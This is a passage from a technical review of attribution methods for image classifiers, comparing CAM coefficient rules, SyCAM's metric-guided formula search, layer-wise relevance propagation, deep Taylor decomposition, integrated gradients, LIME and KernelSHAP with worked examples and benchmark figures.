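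Such a mask can follow details that a 7 by 7 grid cannot show. But a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels to set, compared with 512 coefficients for VGG-16, and Zhang and colleagues consider the optimisation complex. It is also slow. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) reports 33.5 seconds per map for extremal perturbations on one graphics card.

### Metric-guided synthesis: a search for the formula

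Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues (2025), in *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping*, search for a formula instead of a list of numbers. The user of their system, SyCAM, picks a metric, and the system tries formulas and keeps the one that scores best on it. The search runs once, and the formula then works like any fixed rule.

SyCAM builds its formulas from Grad-CAM's mean gradients, Score-CAM's coefficients, Ablation-CAM's coefficients, and versions of the mean gradients that keep the highest 5, 10, 20 or 50 values and set the rest to zero. It can add or multiply two expressions, add twice one expression to another, or apply a ReLU. Three rounds of combining produce about 1,000 formulas, and a fourth would produce more than a million.

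Computing the deletion score of one formula on 4,000 images takes about 18 minutes, so SyCAM first discards formulas that score the same as an earlier one on ten images. It tests the rest on 100 images, then 1,000, then all of them. To pass each stage, a formula must beat the best one so far both on average and on at least half of the images. The search stops after 6 or 24 hours.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues used SyCAM to search for formulas with a low average drop on Pascal VOC with VGG-16, where Grad-CAM scored 30.4%. With only the gradient blocks, the best formula was the ReLU of the mean gradient, at 20.5%. They identify this formula with Grad-CAM++, citing Lerma and Lucas, but the two are only roughly equivalent. Lerma and Lucas discard negative gradients before averaging, whereas this formula discards whole channels whose average gradient is negative. With all the blocks available, the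 best formula was the sum of the Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM coefficients, at 15.6%, slightly better than Score-CAM alone at 16.2%.

They then ran searches on about 3,900 photographs from ten ImageNet classes. Their versions of deletion and insertion both measure a change in confidence, so higher scores are better.

| Network | Deletion, best fixed rule | Deletion, SyCAM | Insertion, best fixed rule | Insertion, SyCAM |
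|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.3601 (Ablation-CAM) | 0.3619 | 0.2287 (Grad-CAM) | 0.2296 |
| VGG-16 | 0.1836 (Ablation-CAM) | 0.1883 | 0.0320 (Score-CAM) | 0.0320 |
| VGG-19 | 0.1824 (Ablation-CAM) | 0.1825 | 0.0346 (Score-CAM) | 0.0346 |

These six searches changed the image in 10 steps, and six more used 30. Five of the twelve returned an existing rule, and the largest gain over the best fixed rule was 2.6%. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues describe no separate test images, so gains this small might not carry over to new images.

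The winning formulas also reveal little about the network. For deletion on VGG-16, SyCAM found a formula that adds twice the mean gradient, the gradient's five highest values, and the Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM coefficients. When the metric used 30 steps instead of 10, the formula had four times the mean gradient instead of twice.

The search also had a criterion besides the stated metric. In a separate search using pictures of English springers, SyCAM chose a formula with a deletion score of 0.4406, although Ablation-CAM, one of its building blocks, scored 0.4513. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues explain that some methods do much better on a few images but not on the rest, and the search requires a win on at least half of the images.

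Their last experiment shows the danger of a badly chosen goal. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and searched for formulas whose heatmaps match the outlined infection. When the goal was to maximise the share of brightness inside the outline, SyCAM selected twice the fifth power of the mean gradient, which raised the share from 15.7% with Grad-CAM to 16.1%. (The factor of two has no effect, since only ratios matter.) In one X-ray, Grad-CAM had highlighted an area outside the patient's body. If the network relied on that area, the Grad-CAM map was a useful warning that a formula fitted to the outline tends to hide. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues acknowledge that using such metrics assumes the model relies on the right area.

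Researchers still write new formulas by hand. In *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Sahar, Madni and colleagues (2026) propose ADAPT-CAM. Its coefficient is near 1 for a channel with stable gradients and smaller for one whose gradients change quickly with the activations. The method recomputes the strength of this effect for each image from the gradients and their rate of change. The coefficients adapt to the image, as in Opti-CAM, but they are not fitted to a measured goal.

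### Can a fitted map be tested fairly?

The main objection to fitting is that it is circular. If a method searches for the map with the best score, a good score is evidence only that the search worked, not that the score measures faithfulness.

A method fitted to one metric can score badly on another. Zhang and McMillan built a method that optimises insertion directly, using five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the picture. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, its insertion score was 0.849, against 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.207, against 0.139 for Grad-CAM, and was the worst of all the methods they tested.

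To see where the high insertion score came from, Zhang and McMillan first identified the channels that mattered most to the original prediction by switching off whichever channel hurt it most, one at a time, until the probability of the class had halved. Then they repeated the insertion test with those channels off. Grad-CAM kept 43% of its insertion score, but the optimised masks kept 82%. The network was classifying the masked pictures correctly largely through other channels, which Zhang and McMillan call pathway rerouting. The optimiser could also start from a completely black picture and make the network predict a chosen class for 97.1% of the classes, because the masks themselves created patterns that the network recognised.

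Defenders of fitting can reply that people can at least inspect an explicit goal and test the result with other measures. Zhang and McMillan's remedy supports this reply. They changed the search to ignore any adjustment that would push an activation further from its value in the original picture. The insertion score fell to 0.590, still above Grad-CAM's, and the deletion score improved to 0.121. With the important channels off, the maps now kept 42% of their insertion score, and the trick with the black picture worked for only 0.1% of the classes. Zhang and McMillan caution that their tests can rank methods but not certify them, partly because switching off channels may put the network in an unnatural state.

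They did not test Opti-CAM, which has fewer ways to inflate its score because it can only combine existing activation maps. On a ResNet-50, those maps are 7 by 7 grids, too coarse for fine patterns. Still, its low insertion score is a reason to be cautious about its record on average drop.

Rules of thumb also involve some circularity. Selvaraju and colleagues compared variants of Grad-CAM by localisation error, and Li and colleagues chose a constant in FD-CAM by experiment. In both cases people fitted the rule themselves, with fewer candidates and no written objective, which makes it harder to check what they fitted it to.

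Writing down an objective can reveal a flaw in it before anyone runs the search. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) consider linear models with a known set of important features. They derive the explanations that maximise recall, the share of those features that score above a threshold. Their solution restricts only the scores of the important features, so an explanation that marks every feature can be optimal. Opti-CAM's objective has a similar flaw, since it does not penalise highlighting irrelevant areas.

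Another way to reduce the circularity is to keep the heatmap out of the objective. In *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) keep the Grad-CAM rule unchanged but add a small gate to the network, which learns to let through features from inside the box around the object. They then check whether the Grad-CAM maps fit the boxes better. On photographs of birds, a localisation score rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while classification accuracy fell only from 74.9% to 74.8%. Training the heatmap itself to match the boxes raised the localisation score to 0.769 but lowered accuracy to 73.7%. The gate removes only part of the circularity, because the boxes are used for both training and testing. The better fit also shows only that the maps moved onto the birds, not that they describe the retrained network more faithfully.

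## The same choice in methods that score pixels directly

Methods that score each pixel without combining activation maps have no channel coefficients, but they still need weights of another kind. A method that passes the class score back through the network needs a rule for dividing each neuron's share among its inputs. One that averages gradients needs a set of points at which to compute them, and one that classifies masked copies of the picture needs a weight for each copy. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions.

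### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the best-known method of the first kind. LRP treats the class score as the "relevance" of the output neuron and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, and a neuron that feeds several others adds up what it receives from them. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the class score, which is completeness over pixels with a baseline score of zero.

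Conservation is as weak a requirement for pixels as completeness was for channels. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) note in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that even a heatmap giving the whole score to the first pixel satisfies it.

LRP therefore needs a rule for dividing a neuron's relevance among its inputs. In the rules below, *z*ᵢ is the activation of input *i* times its weight, and *z* is the sum of these products over all the neuron's inputs. A plus or minus sign means that only the positive or negative products are included. The neuron in the table has a relevance of 4 and three inputs, each with an activation of 1, and their weights are 4, 2 and −2.

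| Rule | Share of input *i* | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | zᵢ / z | 4 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| Epsilon, with ε = 4 | zᵢ / (z + ε) | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | (zᵢ + γzᵢ⁺) / (z + γz⁺) | 3.2 | 1.6 | −0.8 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 1 and β = 0 | zᵢ⁺ / z⁺ | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 4 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2 and β = 1 | 2zᵢ⁺ / z⁺ − zᵢ⁻ / z⁻ | 5.33 | 2.67 | −4 | 4 |

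The basic rule divides the relevance in proportion to what each input contributed. The shares become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, because the denominator *z* is then close to zero. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero (it subtracts ε when *z* is negative), but some relevance is lost. Real software usually sets ε much lower than 4.

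The alpha-beta rule divides the positive and negative amounts separately, with α − β = 1 to conserve the total. Bach and colleagues write it with a plus sign and α + β = 1. With α = 2, the third input receives −4, although it lowered the neuron's sum by only 2. The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive amounts. As γ grows, it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1.

Applying the basic rule to every layer of a ReLU network gives each pixel a score equal to its gradient times its value. HiResCAM computes the same product for each cell of an activation map. These pixel maps are noisy in deep networks.

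### A different rule for each layer

People who use LRP rarely apply one rule throughout. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the usual combination:

1. In the fully connected layers near the output, use the basic rule or the epsilon rule with a small ε.
2. In the convolutional layers, use the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 or α = 2.
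3. In the layer nearest the pixels, often use a "flat" rule that gives all of a neuron's inputs the same share.

They write that this practice had "tacitly emerged" from people looking at heatmaps. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) picks α in a similar way. It recommends α = 2 for the CaffeNet network, where that worked well, and α = 1 for the deeper GoogleNet, where it was more stable. A 2019 overview of LRP, quoted by Sixt and Landgraf in a paper discussed below, advises users to "ask the human what kind of explanation is most understandable for him", which tests an explanation's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

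Kohlbrenner and colleagues then measured what share of the positive relevance fell inside the box around the object, using VGG-16 on ImageNet and CaffeNet on Pascal VOC. The combination of rules located objects and distinguished classes better than a single rule. This test assumes that the network relies on the object, so they checked that covering the object lowered the logit more than covering the background, and it did. The Opti-CAM experiments in the previous section, which measured confidence instead of logits, suggested the opposite for VGG-16.

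When Kohlbrenner and colleagues applied the flat rule to all the convolutional layers, the result looked much like a CAM heatmap. The flat rule spreads each cell's relevance over the pixels in its receptive field without using what those layers computed, so it is a more elaborate form of upsampling.

Some evidence for the gamma rule goes beyond how its heatmaps look. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) reports that a larger γ, especially in the layers near the input, brings the scores closer to Shapley values. This finding is empirical, and LRP's developers do not claim to have settled the question with axioms. Samek, Arras and colleagues say in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the field has no accepted list of axioms for explanations. They see LRP's advantages as speed and freedom from gradient noise, and its drawback as the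 need to design a backward pass for each type of layer.

### The deep Taylor derivation

Montavon and colleagues called the earlier choice of rules "mainly heuristic" and tried to derive it. Their method, deep Taylor decomposition, looks at one neuron at a time. Suppose the neuron's output is ReLU( Σ wᵢxᵢ + b ) and its relevance *R* equals that output. The derivation looks for a root point x̃, a set of inputs at which the output just reaches zero. The neuron is linear between the root and the actual inputs, so

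R = Σ wᵢ · ( xᵢ − x̃ᵢ )

and input *i* receives its own term of the sum. This is a Taylor expansion around the root.

A neuron with several inputs has infinitely many roots. Someone has to choose a direction *v* in which to travel from the actual inputs until the output reaches zero, and input *i* then receives

R · wᵢvᵢ / Σ wₖvₖ

For the neuron in the table above, with no bias, three natural directions lead to three rules:

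| Direction | Root point | Amounts for the three inputs | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink all inputs in proportion | (0, 0, 0) | 4, 2, −2 | Basic |
| Take the shortest way | (0.33, 0.67, 1.33) | 2.67, 0.67, 0.67 | Squared weights |
| Shrink only the inputs with positive weights | (0.33, 0.33, 1) | 2.67, 1.33, 0 | Alpha-beta with α = 1 |

All three sets of amounts add up to 4, but they disagree even on the sign of the third input.

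Montavon and colleagues choose a root based on the values the inputs can take. If the inputs can be any number, they choose the nearest root. If the inputs are nonnegative ReLU activations, they shrink only those with positive weights, which guarantees a root that is also a possible input. They also want every score to be positive or zero, which assumes that nothing in the picture counts against the class. For deeper networks, they treat each neuron's relevance as its activation times a positive constant, so they can reuse the same rules in every layer.

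Sixt and Landgraf (2022) object in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that the range of possible inputs does not determine a unique root. Deep Taylor decomposition has no uniqueness result like the one for Shapley values.

They also show that the theory has a problem whether or not the root points move with the inputs. If the root points stay fixed while the inputs change slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient times the difference between the input and its root, which is nearly the noisy method it was supposed to improve on. If the root points move with the inputs, their movement affects the scores. The theory barely restricts this movement, so one can justify any heatmap by choosing suitable roots.

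The third problem is that a first-order expansion is exact only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, meaning the set of nearby inputs where the network has the same gradient. The usual rules do not ensure this. Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer network with random weights and computed the roots for 1,000 random inputs. With each of the four rules they tried, some roots had a different gradient from the input, so they lay outside its region. Although the network was small and untrained, these counterexamples show that the rules can violate the theory's condition.

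This means the derivation is not a reason to trust heatmaps from the rule with α = 1, but it doesn't prove that the heatmaps are bad.

### Backward rules that lose the later layers

More direct evidence against that rule comes from *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019), which found that the rule's heatmaps hardly depend on the network's last layers, although those layers separate the classes.

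With α = 1, each neuron passes back its relevance in non-negative shares that add up to 1. Passing relevance through many such layers mixes it. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other one. The relevance for "cat" starts entirely on the left neuron, and the relevance for "dog" starts entirely on the right.

| Layers passed | Left neuron's share for "cat" | Left neuron's share for "dog" |
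|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 52% | 48% |
| 3 | 50.4% | 49.6% |

After three layers the two maps are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so only the multiple can still depend on the class, and normalising the heatmap removes it.

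They tested the prediction on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network, using 200 images. For one picture, the VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically the same. Replacing the weights of the later layers with random numbers also left the maps nearly unchanged. This happened with the alpha-beta rule at its usual settings and with several related methods, including guided backpropagation, which supplied the fine detail in the Guided Grad-CAM studies. That detail therefore contains little information about the class, so the class information in Guided Grad-CAM has to come from the Grad-CAM part.

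DeepLIFT, the method behind LIFT-CAM, did not have the problem. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance affect each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT failed in the same way. Methods that use the ordinary gradient, including the basic LRP rule and Grad-CAM, also avoid the problem.

The layer-by-layer combination helps on VGG-16 because the basic rule in the fully connected layers preserves the difference between classes. But the convolutional layers use the alpha-beta rule, so the later layers can only brighten or darken coarse patches of the map, not change the details within them. The combination did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, where the pooling layer sends the same vector to every location and the last convolutions work on a 7 by 7 grid, small enough for a few filters to mix the whole picture.

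In 2022, Leila Arras and colleagues defended the alpha-beta rule with α = 1. It highlighted the right objects particularly well in a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, and they suggested that the loss of information might matter only in networks with very many layers. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, to an accuracy of 93.47%, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Asking a different question changed the maps visibly, but explaining a wrong answer to the same question did not. This architecture combines the question with the image features early on, so the question can affect which objects are highlighted even though the rule ignores the final layers, which choose the answer.

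*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more favourable reading. It accepts that the maps barely change when the network's weights are randomised, but argues that they represent the input information the network used, not a score for each pixel. It also points out that such methods have helped to expose classifiers that rely on misleading correlations. Even if this is right, a map that is the same for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network chose one over the other.

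### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the averaging method behind Integrated Grad-CAM, has a firmer derivation. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues published it in 2017. With x for the picture and x′ for the baseline, Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, states the score of pixel *i* as:

φᵢ = ( xᵢ − x′ᵢ ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

As *t* goes from 0 to 1, the point in the bracket moves in a straight line from the baseline to the picture. A program replaces the integral with an average over a number of points on this line.

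The function f(x) = min(1, x) is flat above x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero, and so is the gradient times the input. Along the line from a baseline of 0 to 2, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Its average is 1/2, so the score is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals f(2) − f(0).

The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is completeness over pixels. With one variable, completeness determines the score once the baseline is fixed. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove the same for any function that depends on only one of its inputs, where a method that satisfies completeness and gives ignored inputs a score of zero must assign the whole difference to that one input.

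With two interacting inputs, the route from the baseline to the picture matters too. Take f(x, y) = x · y² at the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0):

| Route | Score of x | Score of y |
|---|---|---|
| Raise x first, then y | 0 | 1 |
| Raise y first, then x | 1 | 0 |
| Average of these two (the Shapley values) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Every row adds up to 1. The symmetry axiom rules out the first two. For example, the first route would still give 0 and 1 for x · y, where the inputs are interchangeable. The usual uniqueness claim for integrated gradients is that the straight line is the only single route that satisfies symmetry. But the average in the third row is also complete and symmetric, so a proof of uniqueness must either exclude averages of several routes or add another axiom. Sixt and Landgraf also cite 2022 work in which Lundstrom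 and colleagues found flaws in the method's original theoretical motivation.

Researchers have proposed other routes for practical reasons. Sarpong and Commey list some that adapt to the network, some that gradually sharpen a blurred picture, and some that use a generative model to make the pictures along the way look more natural. All of these can satisfy completeness.

The axioms do not determine the baseline either. The first factor in the formula is zero wherever a pixel equals its baseline value, so black pixels score exactly zero when the baseline is black. Common alternatives are the average picture, a blurred copy of the picture, or a random sample of real pictures, with the result averaged over the sample. Taimeskhanov and Garreau show that requiring completeness without specifying a baseline leads to a contradiction, so the choice cannot be avoided that way.

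How much these choices matter depends on the model's curvature. Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that if a method is complete, is linear in the model and gives a score of zero to inputs the model doesn't use, its scores equal the gradient times the difference from the baseline, plus a remainder. Under a continuity condition, a bound on the remainder gets smaller as the model's curvature decreases. Such methods must therefore nearly agree on a nearly linear model if they share a baseline.

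### LIME and KernelSHAP: the weight of a masked copy

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the network. For images it usually works like this:

1. Divide the picture into regions.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of regions covered.
3. Run the copies through the classifier and record the scores.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from a list of which regions are visible, giving each copy a weight in the fit.

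The coefficients of the linear model are the scores of the regions. The weights in the last step express how "local" the explanation should be, so a copy counts more if it resembles the original. A common formula is

weight = e^( −distance² / width² )

The user chooses both the distance measure and the width. No requirement on the final scores determines them, so these weights are heuristic.

KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, fits the same kind of linear model but derives the weights. It asks which weights make the coefficients equal the Shapley values of the regions. For a copy that shows *s* of *n* regions, the answer is

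weight = ( n − 1 ) / ( C(n, s) · s · (n − s) )

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose *s* regions out of *n*. The weight is infinite for the fully visible and the fully covered picture, which means that the linear model must match both scores exactly. This is where completeness comes from. The formula is also symmetric. A copy with only one region visible counts as much as a copy with only one region covered, whereas LIME gives the nearly blank copy little weight because it looks nothing like the original.

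For example, suppose a picture has two regions and its scores follow the invented head from the earlier sections. The score is 4 with both regions visible, 2 with only region 1, and 0 with only region 2 or neither. Suppose also that the fit uses each of the four copies once and does not penalize the size of the coefficients.

| Weights for copies with 0, 1 and 2 regions covered | Region 1 | Region 2 |
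|---|---|---|
| LIME, very wide: 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| LIME, medium: 1, 0.5, 0.0625 | 3.71 | 1.71 |
| LIME, narrow: 1, 0.1, 0.0001 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| KernelSHAP: infinite, 0.5, infinite | 3 | 1 |

With two regions, changing the kernel width moves LIME from one of the earlier rules for coefficients to another. With a narrow kernel, LIME returns the fall in the score when each region is removed, which is the rule behind Ablation-CAM. With a very wide kernel, it weights the samples almost equally and returns the Shapley values, but equal weights generally don't give those values when there are more than two regions.

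KernelSHAP determines the weights, but not what a covered region should contain. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three options: filling the region with a fixed value, filling it with material from other pictures and averaging the scores, or averaging over what it would probably contain given the visible regions. The second and third give the same result only if the regions are statistically independent, which neighbouring parts of a photograph are not. The third also requires a good model of what pictures look like. In practice, both methods use a sample of copies, because even 50 regions allow about 10¹⁵ copies, and the result can change with the sample.

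### Proposals since 2025

Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond to these difficulties by giving up most of the axioms. They start from simple models that output 1 inside a box of input values and 0 outside it, and choose by hand how to explain them. Sums of these models can approximate any continuous model, so linearity then determines the explanations of all the others. With their choice for the boxes, an input's score is the model's average output when that input keeps its value and the others range over all possible values. For x · y² at (1, 1), with inputs between 0 and 1, this gives 1/3 for x and 1/2 for y. The scores sum to 5/6 instead of 1, so the method is not complete. The explanation of the boxes is still a free choice, and different choices give several existing methods.

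Fanale instead combines the existing choices in GRALIS, which averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, but repeats this for many groups of features. It uses Shapley weights for the groups and, like LIME, gives more weight to points near the original. GRALIS is complete only up to a correction. With Shapley weights and a model built from products of features, an effect that requires *d* features together receives 1/*d* of its true value, so the scores for x · y at (1, 1) would add up to 1/2 instead of 1. Fanale can calculate this shortfall exactly. The preliminary test covered 1,187 images of breast tissue.

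Fanale also proves that every additive, linear and continuous attribution method can be written as a weighted average of a feature's contributions in different situations. The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because its final ReLU is not linear. It also does not determine which weights to use.

Relevance propagation requires a further choice in vision transformers. These networks cut the picture into patches and update each patch with a weighted sum of information from the others, using weights, called attention, that they also compute from the picture. Bach and colleagues' rules apply where a neuron adds up a separate contribution from each input, but attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the picture. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 8, one can treat the weight as a constant and pass all the relevance of 4 to the value, or give each factor 2. Both options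 conserve relevance, so conservation doesn't determine which to use. Integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP avoid this choice because they use only the network's gradients or outputs, but they still require their own choices of baseline, route and masking.

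## How much the coefficients change the heatmap

On many modern classifiers, several of the rules for choosing coefficients produce exactly the same heatmap, so the choice between them doesn't matter in practice. Other choices, such as the layer and the score to explain, attract less debate but can change the heatmap more.

### The simplest head

In this example, a network pools each activation map to its mean and then applies one linear layer without a bias. Each map has four cells. Channel 1 has an activation of 8 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere, and channel 2 has an activation of 1 in every cell. Their means are 2 and 1, and both channels have a weight of 1 for the class "train", so the logit is 3.

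| Method | Coefficients | Top left cell | Each other cell | Mean of the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 1 and 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM, HiResCAM | 1/4 and 1/4 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Exact Shapley values of the channels | 2 and 1 | 17 | 1 | 5 |

Every gradient here is 1/4, so the three gradient methods reproduce the CAM map up to a constant factor. Together, the proofs by Draelos and Carin and by Fu and colleagues establish this for all heads of this kind.

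The Shapley values of the channels add up to the logit of 3. The map made from them has a mean of 5 because it counts each channel's strength twice.

The CAM map has more support here. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) points out that the map's cells are the class scores that the head in effect averages. Applying integrated gradients to the locations of the activation maps instead of the pixels gives the same map. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) shows that Grad-CAM, apart from its averaging step, approximates integrated gradients with a single gradient. One gradient is enough on a linear head because the gradient is the same all along the path.

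Cai tries to approximate the Shapley values of the locations, which are 2.25 for one location and 0.25 for each of the other three. These values again equal the CAM map. Two derivations from the same axioms disagree even in the simplest case, because one treats the channels as players and the other the locations.

The disagreement may be hard to see in the final heatmap. After min-max normalisation, both maps are 1 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. If channel 2 were inactive in the bottom right cell, the two remaining cells would have 11% of the maximum brightness with CAM and 4.5% with the Shapley values. The order of the cells would still be the same, so both maps would get the same insertion and deletion scores.

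### Random coefficients as a floor

Cai tested the gradient-based rules on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet with 12 networks, explaining the class that each network predicted. For comparison, one method gave every channel a random coefficient between −1 and 1. With the activation maps from the layer just before the pooling, ResNet-18 had these results, in percent:

| Coefficients | Average drop (lower is better) | Increase in confidence (higher is better) | Average brightness of the map |
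|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.15 | 6.64 | 20.24 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 19.86 | 31.30 | 41.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.73 | 33.77 | 38.84 |
| ShapleyCAM | 18.71 | 33.92 | 38.68 |

Replacing random coefficients with Grad-CAM's lowers the average drop by 52 points. Adding ShapleyCAM's second-order term lowers it by another 0.02 points. Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM differed by at most 0.07 points on each of the eight convolutional networks, and ShapleyCAM was worse on four.

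Cai nevertheless concludes that the second-order term typically makes explanations more accurate. Part of the evidence is a combined score, which is higher when the average drop is low, the map is dark, and the map stays the same when the method recomputes it from the masked picture. ShapleyCAM improved this score on all eight networks, but only by 0.06 to 0.15 points out of 100. With so many images, the gain is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to matter to someone looking at a heatmap.

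Most of the large gap between random coefficients and Grad-CAM seems to come from choosing the right channels, but some of it may come from brightness. The random maps were only about half as bright, so they hid more of the picture. On EfficientNet-B0, though, the difference in brightness was much smaller (17% against 26%), and the average drop was still 69.1% with random coefficients and 25.0% with Grad-CAM.

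The rules differ more on VGG-16, whose head has several nonlinear steps. The average drop there ranged from 20.4% for XGrad-CAM to 25.1% for HiResCAM, while random coefficients gave 72.4%. Jung and Oh found a similar spread when they covered the highlighted area and measured the fall in confidence, where a larger fall is better. On ImageNet, the fall ranged from 27.5% with Score-CAM to 33.0% with LIFT-CAM. On COCO, whose pictures usually contain several objects, it ranged from 17.4% with Score-CAM to 26.8% with Ablation-CAM.

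### One layer earlier

Cai repeated the test with maps from a slightly earlier layer. In ResNet-18 this was the last convolutional layer, which comes before the final ReLU. In Swin-T, a small vision transformer that computes attention within windows of the picture, it was the first normalisation layer of the last block. The table gives the average drop in percent.

| Coefficients | ResNet-18, before pooling | ResNet-18, last convolution | Swin-T, before pooling | Swin-T, last block |
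|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.15 | 72.26 | 73.23 | 70.38 |
| Grad-CAM | 18.73 | 20.03 | 31.89 | 85.97 |
| HiResCAM | 18.73 | 21.47 | 31.89 | 89.56 |
| XGrad-CAM | 18.73 | 48.36 | 31.89 | 76.20 |
| LayerCAM | 19.84 | 23.33 | 32.23 | 89.14 |
| ShapleyCAM | 18.71 | 20.04 | 31.92 | 74.69 |

Before the pooling, the choice among these rules hardly matters on either network. At the last convolution of ResNet-18, XGrad-CAM does 28 points worse than Grad-CAM, although the two are identical a few steps later. This is probably because XGrad-CAM divides by a channel's total activation. Before a ReLU, positive and negative activations can cancel, which brings the total close to zero and makes the coefficient enormous.

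On VGG-16, HiResCAM's average drop rose from 25.1% before the average pooling to 73.3% at the last convolution, barely better than random coefficients at 75.0%. The likely reason is a max-pooling step between the two layers, which passes on only the largest of four neighbouring activations. The gradient is then zero in the other three cells, so HiResCAM leaves them dark, which can make the map a poor mask even if it describes the computation correctly.

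Moving to an earlier layer can also improve a score. On EfficientNet-B0, it cut Grad-CAM++'s average drop from 30.4% to 16.9%. But it also raised the maps' average brightness from 23% to 42%, so the lower drop is weak evidence that the earlier layer explains the network better.

On the transformer, Grad-CAM's coefficients did worse than random ones when the maps came from inside the last block. The same happened on the three larger Swin networks, where the average drop was 82% to 87% for Grad-CAM and about 67% for the random method. Here the second-order term made a visible difference, lowering the drop by 9 to 22 points. But this only brought ShapleyCAM to about the level of random coefficients, which it beat on two of the four networks by at most two points.

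One group of variants clearly beat random coefficients there. They set every negative product of gradient and activation to zero before adding up the channels, and with Grad-CAM's gradients this gave an average drop of 52.5% on Swin-T. Cai does not trust these variants because of a test on ResNet-18 with a picture of a cat and a dog. When the class to explain was "yellow lady's slipper", a flower that the network ranked as the least likely class, they still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM highlighted essentially nothing.

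### The score to explain

A gradient method also has to take the gradient of something, and the logit is only one option. Suppose the example network has a second class, "bus", with weights of 0 and 1. Its logit is 1, so softmax gives "train" a probability of 88%, and its CAM map is 1 in every cell. With the same Grad-CAM rule, and up to a constant factor, the map for "train" is:

| Score to explain | Top left cell | Each other cell |
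|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | 1 |
| Probability | 8 | 0 |
| Logit plus logarithm of the probability | 9.95 | 1 |

The sum in the last row is the payoff behind ShapleyCAM. Cai calls it ReST, short for residual softmax target-class, and uses it for all the methods in the main benchmark. Write *M*_c for the logit map of the class in question, *M*ₖ for the logit map of a rival class, and *p* for the probabilities. Before the final ReLU, the maps are

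probability: p_c · Σ pₖ ( M_c − Mₖ )

ReST: M_c + Σ pₖ ( M_c − Mₖ )

where the sums run over the rival classes. The probability map shows what favours a train over a bus, so channel 2, which supports both equally, drops out. The logit map shows what supports a train, whether or not it also supports a bus. Neither is a mistake, but they answer different questions.

In a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the boxer, and subtracting the maps for rival classes removed that highlight. The probability map failed on a picture that the network classified as an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The rival probabilities were almost zero, which made the whole map almost zero. Normalisation would restore the map's brightness in exact arithmetic, so this failure probably comes from rounding. ReST avoids it by keeping a full copy of the logit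 map.

For Grad-CAM on ResNet-18, Cai reports an average drop of 30.2% with the logit, 32.6% with the probability and 18.7% with ReST. The ReST row in the table comparing the three scores repeats ShapleyCAM's figures, but the benchmark's figure for Grad-CAM is nearly the same. On these numbers, the choice of score matters several hundred times as much as the second-order term.

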